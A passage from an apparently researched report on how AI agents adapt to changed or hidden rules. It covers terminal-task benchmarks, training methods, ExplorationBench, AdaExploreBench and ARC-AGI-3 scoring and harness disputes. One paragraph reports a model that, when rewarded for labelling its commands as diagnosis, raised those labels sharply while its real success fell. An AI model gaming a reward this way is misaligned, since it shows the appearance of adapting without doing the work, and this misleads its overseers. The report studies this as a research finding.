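| 3 | 50 | 7.6 | 87% | 11% | 87% |

With one attempt left, the agent should try the key again after one failure and use the hammer after two. If 30% of chests have changed, the chance that this chest has changed is already 68% after one failure, so the agent should switch to the hammer at once.

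The example also shows that an agent that adapts and one that doesn't can get similar ordinary scores. With three attempts at each chest, an agent that always uses the key opens 99.2% of normal chests and no changed ones, so it opens 0.95 × 99.2% = 94.2% of all chests. An agent that tries the key twice and then the hammer opens 96% of normal chests and all the changed ones, for a total of 96.2%. The two agents differ by only 2 percentage points on the usual mix of chests, but by 100 points on the changed chests alone.

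### What training teaches

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on 9 million of these games, played by a scripted player that switched tools with a probability equal to its estimate of the chance that the lock had changed. The models learned to copy this player closely. On the kind of chest where 5% of locks change, they gave the hammer a 22% probability after one failure and 56% after two.

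The researchers then trained the models further by reinforcement learning, with a reward for leaving the room in time. This improved the models' choices both when they should switch to the hammer and when they should not, even though the key worked in most rewarded games, which might have taught them to keep trying it. The share on the hammer fell to 10% after one failure, when switching is still the worse choice, and rose to 77% after two, when it is the better one. On chests where 30% of locks change, the share after one failure rose from 67% to 84%.

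However, the models had to have already tried switching early to learn it. The researchers also made training data in which the player rarely switched early. When the player switched in 1 of every 23 decisions after two failures, the model learned to switch in 9 of 10 runs that used small groups of attempts. When the player switched in 1 of 232 or fewer, the model didn't learn to switch in any of 90 runs, and reinforcement learning made switching even rarer.

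This happens because of how the training method, GRPO, works. The model makes a group of attempts at the same puzzle, and GRPO strengthens the actions in the attempts that did better than the group's average. If none of the attempts switches and wins, the model learns nothing about switching from that group. Across 400 runs, the model had about a 50% chance of learning to switch when the expected number of groups containing a successful switch was around 35. With four or eight times as much training, the model learned a switch that had been too rare before in 15 of 20 runs.

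Runs that learned to switch tools nearly always did so for all nine kinds of obstacle in the test. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. The model had learned a general habit of trying the other tool after the usual one fails. This modest adaptation came from ordinary reward. However, the models are tiny, and their world has only one kind of surprise. The researchers also looked at OLMo-3, a normal 7-billion-parameter language model, but it could not play whole games well enough for the same experiment.

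Singh and colleagues got a compatible result in a more realistic setting. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on thousands of terminal tasks and tested it on the Endless Terminals pairs. The last column shows the success rate on altered tasks divided by the success rate on original ones.

| Training | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Adaptation gap (points) | Share of success that survives |
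|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| GRPO on ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| ECHO on ordinary tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| GRPO, half the tasks altered | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |
| The same, with the model stating the purpose of each command | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 59% |

Training with GRPO on ordinary tasks raised the model's score on the original tasks by 20 points but widened the gap between original and altered tasks, which Singh and colleagues present as a failure to improve adaptation. The gap widened partly because a model that succeeds more often has more successes to lose. The model kept about a fifth of its success rate when tasks were altered, both before and after training. Training therefore made it more skilled in the known environment, but proportionally no better or worse at handling changes.

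ECHO, another training method, also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print in reply to its commands. This nearly doubled the share of its success that the model kept when tasks were altered, although it had not practised on any altered tasks. Learning what to expect may help a model notice when something unexpected happens, but the experiment did not test this explanation directly.

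Practice on altered tasks helped most, as one would expect if a model can learn to change its method only after such a change has succeeded in training. But the altered test tasks came from the same pipeline as the training tasks, so the model may have learned the kinds of change that AGNI tends to make. On altered versions of the separate TB-Lite tasks, the same practice raised success only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

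Rewarding the outward signs of adaptation did not work well. In one experiment, the model earned extra reward for trying new fixes after labelling a command as diagnosis or revision. The share of failures soon followed by one of those labels rose from 31.5% to 88.2%, but the model's success rate on altered tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%.

### Changed recipes and moved objects

*Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a software agent can unlearn a fact, which is a different problem from choosing among several methods it already knows. The test used a text version of Minecraft, a game where players gather materials and turn them into tools. The researchers changed which ingredients an item needs, which action produces it (mining, crafting or smelting), or both. The agent was told only whether each step had succeeded.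 Its score was the share of 67 items whose ingredients it had learned correctly.

The agent XENON plans with a 7-billion-parameter language model, but ordinary program code corrects the agent's knowledge of the task. The code counts how often each action has succeeded or failed for each item. Once all three actions have repeatedly failed for an item, the code treats the item's ingredient list as wrong and replaces it with the ingredients of similar items that the agent has already made. XENON scored about 97% under every change to the rules.

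Lee and colleagues also ran versions in which the language model had to correct its own mistakes. When it had to correct the ingredients, the score was 57% under normal rules and 30% under the most heavily altered ingredients. When it had to correct the actions, the score fell from 93% to 12%, the same as with no correction of actions.

The model in these tests was small, and newer models probably revise their beliefs better. Lee and colleagues also knew in advance that a failure must come from a wrong action or a wrong ingredient, and they built that knowledge into XENON's code. XENON adapts within the range of changes its developers foresaw, much like the harnesses that carry over to some new games but not others.

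Changes in the middle of a task are milder when only the position of something changes. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *MAP*, used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and moved the object the agent needed at a random moment. They compared three versions of a model with 4 billion parameters:

| Model | Usual task | Object moved |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 58.5% | 45.6% |
| Trained on expert solutions | 78.2% | 64.8% |
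| Trained to explore and make a map first | 87.1% | 79.5% |

Training on expert solutions raised the score in the known environment by almost 20 points, but the model still lost about 13 points when the object moved, as the untrained version did. The model that had learned to explore first also improved in the known environment, but it lost only 7.6 points when the object moved. It was more likely to search again and needed fewer extra steps.

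### Do lower scores on altered tasks show a failure to adapt?

An altered task may be harder for any solver. The altered log-counting task includes all the original work plus discovering the encoding, and Singh and colleagues' agents had at most 32 turns. Even a perfectly adaptable agent could therefore have an adaptation gap above zero. But the models recovered most of the gap once they knew about the change, so the altered tasks were mostly within their abilities. Describing the change also saves a capable agent from having to investigate, so the recovered part of the gap is not purely a measure of poor adaptation.

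Singh and colleagues did not test people on the tasks, so the average gap of 30.7 points on Endless Terminals does not show that the models adapt badly by human standards. Skilled programmers might lose 5 points or 20. Comparisons between models are more reliable because all seven had the same tasks and limits.

AGNI prompts GPT-5.5 for changes that measurably lower a weaker agent's success, and keeps only those that defeat the original solution. The drop in average success on Endless Terminals tasks, from 84.1% to 53.4%, therefore overstates the harm an ordinary change would do. Suppose, as an invented figure, that one software update in ten breaks the usual method and the other nine make no difference. Average success would then fall only to 0.9 × 84.1% + 0.1 × 53.4% = 81.0%, so an agent could seem reliable for a long time in a changing office even if it adapted poorly when its usual method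 broke.

Measuring adaptation still requires selecting changes that break the original solution, because a model does not need to adapt if the old solution works. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 74.2% of altered tasks on Endless Terminals, even though the original solution fails on every one. On the three sets, at most 2.7% of any model's successful attempts avoided the changed component. A few models may have used a sturdier method from the start, such as a program that routinely checks a file's encoding. But repeating a remembered solution cannot explain most of these successes, so the best models in the study adapted often.

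GPT-5.5 both built the pairs and was one of the models tested, which could have raised or lowered its score. AGNI's changes target assumptions found in GPT-5.5's attempts, so they should be especially hard for GPT-5.5. The other models encountered the changed components about as often, though, so this disadvantage was probably small.

AGNI discards any altered task that GPT-5.5 fails eight times in a row. A task on which GPT-5.5 has a 50% chance of success per attempt almost always survives this filter, but one with a 5% chance survives only about a third of the time (1 − 0.95^8 ≈ 0.34). The filter therefore removes many of the tasks that are hardest for GPT-5.5, but it doesn't take the other models' failures into account. As a result, GPT-5.5's 74.5% score on altered tasks is probably too high, and its adaptation gap too small.

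The filter also limits how difficult the test can be. A model that adapts better than GPT-5.5 can show it by succeeding more consistently, but AGNI has already removed many of the changes that only such a model could handle. GPT-5.5's rank is the least trustworthy result in the study, but the reversals between GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and between GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20 do not depend on it.

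## What happens when the rules or the goal are hidden?

The agents in the altered terminal tasks knew what they had to do and how computers usually behave, and only one detail had changed. Many environments leave out more than that. Incompleteness is the absence of something a system needs to know, so that it has to find it out. A card game can illustrate the four main kinds:

- Missing state: the player knows the rules but can't see the opponent's cards.
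- Missing rules: the player can see every card but doesn't know which cards beat which.
- Missing goal: the player knows what every move does but not what counts as winning.
- Out-of-date knowledge: the player learned the rules correctly, and then the host changed one without announcing it. AGNI's altered terminal tasks are of this kind.

Hidden state is usually easier to handle than hidden rules or goals. A player who can't see the opponent's cards can still list every hand the opponent might hold, but a player who doesn't know the rules may not even know which possibilities to list.

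### Superhuman poker still has known rules

AI systems have beaten the best people at several games with hidden information. Libratus and DeepStack defeated professional poker players. According to *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program called Ataraxos has since become far stronger than any human at Stratego, a board game in which players can't see which enemy piece is which. These games are hard. A poker player who raises only with good cards reveals when they have them, so a strong strategy has to bluff at the right frequency.

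Even so, the player lacks very little information. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík et al., 2021) defines an information state as the set of all past courses of play that a player cannot tell apart. In poker, these differ only in the opponent's private cards, because everything else is public.

Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, describe ReBeL, a program that beat a top professional at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. They assume that all players know the rules, which lets them treat hidden cards as a problem of probability. In their simplified game, each of two players gets one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a second version, only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, a player announces how likely they would be to take each action with each possible card, and the referee picks an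 action using the probabilities for the card the player actually holds. After every action, both players can work out how likely each card has become. The position consists of the public actions and 104 probabilities, one for each card that each player might hold. Both players have the same information in this version, so a program can search ahead much as it would in chess.

For example, suppose the opponent is equally likely to hold a jack, a queen or a king, and always raises with a king, never with a queen and one time in three with a jack. After a raise, a king is three times as likely as a jack, so the opponent has a king 75% of the time and a jack 25%. To work this out, the player must know which cards exist and how the opponent plays. Brown and colleagues also explain how ReBeL can play without knowing a real opponent's strategy. ReBeL still needs the rules, because it learns by playing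 against itself, and something has to deal the cards and decide who won.

Superhuman poker play is therefore strong performance in a known environment. It is good evidence that a system can act well under uncertainty, but not that it can discover how an unfamiliar environment works.

### What a flexible agent has to do

Suppose an alarm on a machine depends in some unknown way on temperature and pressure, and an operator is considering three rules:

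| Test | Temperature alone matters | Both must be high | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Only temperature high | Alarm | Silence | Alarm |
| Only pressure high | Silence | Silence | Alarm |

The operator has to choose informative actions. Setting both temperature and pressure high is useless because all three rules predict an alarm. The operator also has to keep track of every rule that still fits the results. If raising only the temperature sets off the alarm, two rules remain, and an operator who settles on "temperature alone" may be wrong. Raising only the pressure would show which of the two is correct.

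Suppose the operator correctly concludes that only temperature matters, but a month later the machine gets hot and the alarm stays silent. If the alarm always follows its rule, this one failed prediction shows that the rule has changed. The operator then has to explore again, and may need a hypothesis that was not on the original list, such as that only pressure matters.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and AI models explore. Its benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds with hidden rules. Players first explore without a goal, then have to predict a hidden part of the picture, spot when a rule changes, or reach a target arrangement. The researchers tested 517 people and five models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet, and people did better on all three kinds of test.

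People and models also explored differently. People used about 12.5% of their actions to restart the world and another 12.5% to wait and see what happened, while no model used as much as 7% on the two combined. After a restart, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as an experimenter does to see the effect of one change. Some models detected that the test contradicted the rules they had learned but still answered by the old rules.

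The size of the gap between people and models is less certain than its direction. For each problem, the human score is the 80th percentile of twenty people's results, while each model had a single attempt. Warrier and colleagues also note that they have not shown that restarting is why people did better.

### Discovering rules that contradict the manual

Newer models do much better at finding hidden rules. *ExplorationBench* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) has two artificial worlds whose rules conflict with what a model would expect. AlienCode is a small programming language with 31 hidden rules, and AlienLogic is a formal proof system with 24. Each comes with a partly false manual. In AlienCode, for example, the instruction to print 100 prints 127, and a command described in the manual as counting positions from zero counts them from one.

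A model reads the manual and some worked examples, then has four rounds to run its own experiments. After each round, it must solve 70 new problems without running anything. On AlienCode, no run scored above 15.7% before exploring. After four rounds, the best run of Claude Opus 5 had risen from 3.8% to 89.0%, and that of GPT-5.6 Sol from 11.0% to 88.1%. When the models had the same number of turns to think but got no results from the environment, all ten scored between 0.5% and 11.0%. The models that improved could not have remembered or guessed the rules, so they must have learned them during the test.

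In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a single program that revealed the two most important rules, and the model's score rose from 11.0% to 81.9% in that round. The choice of experiments matters. When every model received the same randomly generated experiments, the median score was 5.7%.

They also argue that models learn better when they design the experiments themselves. When models had to repeat the experiments from their own best runs without choosing them, the median fell from 67.4% to 41.2%. But 67.4% is the median of each model's best result in three runs, while 41.2% comes from single runs. The median of the models' three-run averages is 43.0%, hardly above 41.2%, so lucky runs may explain much of the difference.

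Luck mattered a lot for some models. Three runs of Kimi K3 scored between 5.7% and 79.0%, although a given run's score barely changed when the model answered the questions again. GPT-5.6 Sol was more consistent, and its worst run scored 73.8%.

On AlienLogic, the best score after exploring was 81.0%, but every model scored above 95% when told the rules, so the models' difficulty was in discovering them. On AlienCode, the models often had trouble using the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.5% when told all the rules in advance, 19 points below its best run when it had to discover them itself, probably because exploring gave it practice.

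### When the rules change without notice

ExplorationBench's rules stay the same throughout. Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaExploreBench*, published in October 2026, test what happens when they change. Each of the benchmark's 256 episodes is a series of decisions in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity or manufacturing. The agent sees eight numbers describing a case and chooses one of four actions, ordered from the weakest intervention to the strongest. Only three of the numbers matter. A hidden rule combines them in one of four ways:

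- It adds them up, so that a high value on one can make up for a low value on another.
- It requires every condition to hold, so the weakest one decides.
- It requires only one condition to hold, so the strongest one decides.
- It checks them in a fixed order of priority, and the first clear one decides.

An episode has 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, the agent may invent up to 16 test cases, or probes, and see how much each of the four actions would earn in them. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes unannounced. Another number replaces one of the three that mattered, and the effect of one of the remaining two reverses. The rule still combines the three numbers in the same way. In the main test, the change alters the best action in about half of the later cases.

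The main measure, calibrated accuracy, gives partial credit for choices that are nearly as good as the best one:

calibrated accuracy = (average credit − average credit of random choices) ÷ (1 − average credit of random choices)

The best action in a case earns a credit of 1, the worst earns 0, and the others earn something in between, depending on their payoffs. Random choices score about 0% and perfect choices 100%. Each model also describes the rule just before the change and again at the end, and the last column below shows how well the two descriptions capture what changed.

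| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Average number of different probes | Recognition of the change (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 88 | 63.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 99 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 113 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 42 | 25.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 23 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6% | 13 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 8 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 5 | 6.3 |

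Six models had learned enough before the change for a drop in performance to be measurable. Their scores fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. They then partly recovered, but in the last two batches each was still 6.9 to 19.2 points below its earlier level.

In 36.3% of the episodes in which a model gave both descriptions, the two were identical, so the model reported no change. The rate was 65.6% for GPT-6 Luna and 12.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some of these models had not understood the original rule either, so an identical description does not always mean that a model kept relying on something it had learned.

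In one episode, a strong model missed evidence that it had collected itself. GPT-6 Sol was scheduling work in a factory. At first, a falling output rate on the production line called for stronger intervention, but this rule later reversed, so that a rising rate did. The model ran two probes that differed only in this rate. When the rate was rising instead of falling, authorising overtime earned more and reordering the work earned less, which pointed to the reversal. In the next batch, the model met a case with a sharply falling rate and chose the strongest action, moving the work to another line. This earned −0.33, whereas reordering would have earned 0.50. At the end of the episode, the model still described the old effect, although it had correctly identified the number that had replaced another.

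### Is the difficulty in finding evidence or in using it?

Wang and colleagues ran three variations to find out why the models did badly. None of the variations included Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model.

Removing the rule change raised calibrated accuracy by an average of 6.2 points across six models, or 5.3 points if a seventh, Qwen3.5-9B, is included. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained 14.7 points, but GPT-6 Sol gained only 0.6. GPT-6 Sol made 57 probes without the rule change and 99 with it, so the comparison may understate how much the change lowered its accuracy. Still, it scored only 62.5% when the rule stayed fixed, so it has trouble learning the rule in the first place.

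The second variation gave the models more evidence by leaving past cases and the agent's decisions in the conversation. The software normally deletes these and keeps only the payoffs. The change raised the average by 9.4 points, or 10.3 with the seventh model included. In the third variation, the models had to make more probes, and the average fell by 2.0 points. The researchers conclude that models can use good evidence but choose poor probes, although they did not measure probe quality directly.

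The second result has another possible explanation. The past cases resemble the upcoming ones, so a model can copy what worked in the most similar case without understanding the rule. Gemma 4 12B gained 15.9 points from seeing its past cases, but its score for identifying which numbers matter fell from 53.2 to 50.3. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained 17.5 points, but its recognition of the change did not improve. These gains look more like looking up answers in Chollet's table of stored situations than like better learning of hidden rules.

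The models' instructions also helped them by naming the four kinds of rule, warning that the rule may change, and suggesting that a much worse batch can be a sign of a change. An agent in an unfamiliar workplace would get no such help, so a high score here would be limited evidence of flexibility. The low scores are harder to explain away, although five of the eight models are small or lightweight, and the researchers did not test GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model. Three annotators judged whether 40 of the episodes were realistic, but no people played them, so it is unclear whether 67.3% is poor by human standards.

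### Unstated aims in a shifting world

AdaExploreBench tells agents their goal, which is to earn as much as possible. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, published in February, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) leave part of the goal unstated and combine this with the other kinds of incompleteness. In their Grid Game, an agent has to collect three keys and open a door, but it sees only the 5 × 5 squares around it, and some of what it sees is wrong. The map has only two keys. The agent may get the third from a "rule tile", whose behaviour it has to discover. If the agent has plenty of energy, the tile produces a key half the time. If its energy is low and a hazard is next to the tile, the tile becomes a hazard too. Hidden squares can also turn into keys when the agent pays to reveal them.

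The world shifts every 25 steps, for example by making moves less reliable. Every 50 steps the agent jumps to another place, and after 100 steps its own actions may start to cost more or fail more often. The researchers also track two aims that they do not state, which are to take few steps and to earn a high score. Each model played 50 games on each size of grid:

| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
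|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka stress that the ranking changes with the size of the grid, and suggest that different strategies suit different conditions. Chance could explain most of these changes in ranking. Over 50 games, a model with a true win rate of 40% will often win anywhere from 26% to 54%. Their experiments that tested one difficulty at a time, such as noise, used only five games per setting, which is too few to support their finding that moderate noise can help.

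The results also suggest that some models partly worked out the unstated aims. GPT-5 mini won in the fewest steps, averaging 41.7 on the largest grid, compared with 85.2 for GPT-5.2. But the averages cover only games that a model won, and a model that wins mostly easy games will need fewer steps. Moving efficiently also saves energy and avoids hazards, so it helps a model open the door even if the number of steps doesn't matter. The instructions also tell the model that finishing is not its only job and that actions have costs. ARC-AGI-3, which also hides both the rules and the goal, is a clearer test of whether a system can work out what it is supposed to achieve.

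The Grid Game has no human results, and a perfect player might not win every game. If the two rule tiles were the only source of the third key, an ideal player would get it only 75% of the time (1 − 0.5²). A 50% success rate may therefore be closer to the best possible than it seems.

### Judging how a system learns

In their 2025 proposal for testing AI on novel games, Ying and colleagues set out three ways to measure the learning itself and not only the final score:

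- Count how much experience the system needs. An evaluator can limit the number of attempts, or count how many a system needs to reach the average human level.
- Study how it explores. In earlier experiments that they describe, people headed for the parts of a game that would reveal its rules, while a standard reinforcement-learning program wandered widely.
- Examine what it believes about the game. Some systems write their theory of the game as a program that anyone can read. An evaluator can put questions to a language model, or look for traces of the rules inside its network.

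In ExplorationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol made its biggest gain in the first round, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made its biggest gain in the fourth and was still improving when the test ended. Because a final score depends on when the evaluator stops, a learning curve is a better way to see which system learned faster.

The same benchmark also shows why evaluators should compare what a model reports with what it does. When a model had correctly stated every rule an AlienCode problem required, it solved the problem only 73.4% of the time, and when it had left out or misstated at least one, it still succeeded 34.6% of the time. A model can therefore state a rule without being able to use it, and can sometimes use one it hasn't stated.

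Ying and colleagues also want games that ordinary people can learn, so that evaluators can compare people and machines with the same amount of experience. Of the four benchmarks with hidden rules described here, only AutumnBench has results from people on the same tasks, and it compares them with models from 2025. Ying and colleagues' later study, *AI GameStore*, also tested people, and the models did worst on games that required memory, planning or learning how the game works. But the games were short and were described to the models in advance, so the results are weak evidence of how people or models would learn a game with hidden rules over several hours.

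Games also stop being novel once developers can train on similar ones, so the proposal calls for a process that keeps producing new kinds. AdaExploreBench can generate new episodes easily and already includes 1,000 published for training. Systems trained on them may well get better at this family of rules, and a high score would then be another result in a known environment.

Ying and colleagues acknowledge that success in games may not carry over to the real world. The worlds in these tests are small, and most respond at once. Zhang and colleagues point out that real scientific experiments can be slow, expensive, noisy or impossible to undo. In AlienCode, a model can easily run dozens of experiments, so even a score of 89% does not show that it would choose experiments well if it could run only two.

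## What did the rise from under 1% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 show?

ARC-AGI-3 hides both the rules and the goal, so a system has to work out more than in most tests with hidden rules. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, the best AI models scored under 1%, and in November one scored 100%. Part of the rise came from better models and part from a change in the software around them. Companies may also have trained their models for this kind of game.

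### The puzzles that came first

Chollet published the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 in 2019, and ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. According to the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, people take about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, which combines several rules. Language models that answered without reasoning step by step did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years, and scores rose sharply only with OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 in late 2024. In *Results*, ARC Prize's table of model scores, GPT-6.2 scores 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. By comparison, the average human tester solved at most 53% of one set of hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, according to a calculation from ARC Prize's data in the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*.

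A specialised system can do well on ARC-AGI-1 without any broad ability. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, trained from scratch on ARC data. It solved about 76% of the public test puzzles, and training and testing together took a little over four hours on one chip. The same approach solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 is therefore weaker evidence of generality than it seemed in 2019.

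### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3 the player sees a screen of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The screen changes only when the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. ARC Prize's designers aimed for at least six levels per game. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The AI model's instructions amount to "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," with some notes on how to reply.

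ARC Prize published 25 of the 135 games as a demonstration. It uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models through their companies' servers, and the last 55 for its own competition, in which entries run offline. It made the hidden games harder than the public ones and rejected games that a player could win by luck. Outside the tutorial levels, pressing buttons at random should solve a level at most once in 10,000 tries.

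To find out whether people could solve the games, ARC Prize brought members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. The paper reports 486 participants and 414 candidate games. Each person had one attempt at each game, with a prompt to stop after 20 minutes, and received a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they finished. A game qualified if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it completed every level.

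### How the score works

For each level that an AI finishes, ARC Prize compares the number of actions it took with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that also takes 10 scores 100%. An AI that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. These are the examples in the scoring guide that ARC Prize publishes. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them. In official tests the 1% case should not arise, because ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline on a level. A finished level therefore earns at least 4%. (The formula printed in the paper caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text and the scoring guide both give 115%.)

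Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first carries 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, and each game's score is capped at 100%. An agent that finishes only the first three levels, at exactly the human pace, scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15 = 40%. That is higher than the 25% scored by an agent that works out the game and finishes all five levels, but needs twice the human number of actions on each.

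The score can therefore greatly understate an agent's competence, but agents showed little competence in the March 2026 results. An agent would score about 0.35% by finishing only the tutorial level, at human speed, in four of 55 six-level games. It would score the same by finishing only the tutorial level in all 55 games, using nearly four times as many actions as a person.

ARC Prize has changed the human baseline since launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original rule, which used the second-best of ten first-time players and capped each level's score at 100%. In April, ARC Prize switched to the median player and raised the cap to 115%. It had found that one unlucky early choice on one level made the second-best player's action count impossible to match, and that players who beat the baseline on almost every level still fell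 short of 100% because of a single poor one.

The new baseline for each level is the median of only the people who finished it, not of everyone who tried the game. If an even number finished, ARC Prize uses the slower of the middle two, so the third-fastest of four sets the baseline. Only two of 14 people completed the game bp35, so the slower of them sets the baseline for its last level. An AI that beats that baseline has beaten one person, though that person did better than the 12 who didn't finish.

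The extra 15% also makes a score of 100% slightly easier to reach than it sounds, although an agent must still finish every level. For example, an agent that earns the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game and takes 11 actions on the last level, where the baseline is 10, gets only 83% for that level. The bonus from the first four levels more than makes up the difference, so the agent still scores 100% for the game.

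### What would a person score?

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the launch results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human score means that at least two testers completed each game, not that a typical person would score 100%. In the data that ARC Prize released for the 25 public games, players completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). OpenAI later used the same logs to estimate that the average tester would have scored 48%.

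A forum user, momom2, called the contrast "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its statistics to get the result it wanted. That is a fair complaint about the slogan but less fair about the underlying gap, because no reasonable choice of baseline would have brought 0.26% near 48%. momom2 also objected that the score cannot register superhuman play and so is close to a yes-or-no measure of whether a system matches the best human. The score does have that ceiling, but it has separated models well enough below it, with later results of 8%, 30%, 63% and 81%.

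### The record in 2026

The main official scores on the semi-private games follow. The standard harness gives every model the same plain interface. The Provider Adapter, which ARC Prize added later, lets a model use its company's general features for handling long conversations.

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 0.37% | – |
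| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores from October onwards come from *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the year's results (Faisal, 2026). ARC Prize's own table gives each model's best score without naming the harness, but Fable 5.2's 97.7% must come from a non-standard setup. The March figure uses the original baseline, under which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% and trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Under the revised rules, the paper lists Opus 4.6 at 0.50% and Gemini at 0.40%. Differences that small depend on a few levels.

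Scores on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles were a poor guide to scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on the puzzles and 7.8% on the games. Opus 5 scored slightly lower on the puzzles, at 90.4%, but about four times as high on the games. In November, Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines scored 81.7% on the puzzles and 2.6% on the games. By then models had become very good at a puzzle format that had been public for seven years, but for many of them that skill did not carry over to a new format that ARC Prize had built to test the same underlying ability.

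### The dispute over harnesses

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI because the same model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the official harness of the time. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, which is the extended thinking a model does before it replies. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes beside them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game again on each turn. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

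OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but OpenAI's figure is for the public games and Opus 5's is for the harder hidden ones. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones. The settings clearly helped GPT-5.6 Sol, but they may well not have put it ahead of Opus 5.

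Chollet replied that harnesses built for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, are not allowed, but that general settings are fair if a company offers them to all its customers and did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that letting companies use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if the testers report the settings and the cost. The fairness of the July comparison was also in question, and according to The Decoder, the main issue was whether ARC Prize had tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered.

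When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September, it therefore reported results for both harnesses. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes that it chooses to write in its visible reply. The Provider Adapter preserves Astra's private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra in each at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through before it acts:

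| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

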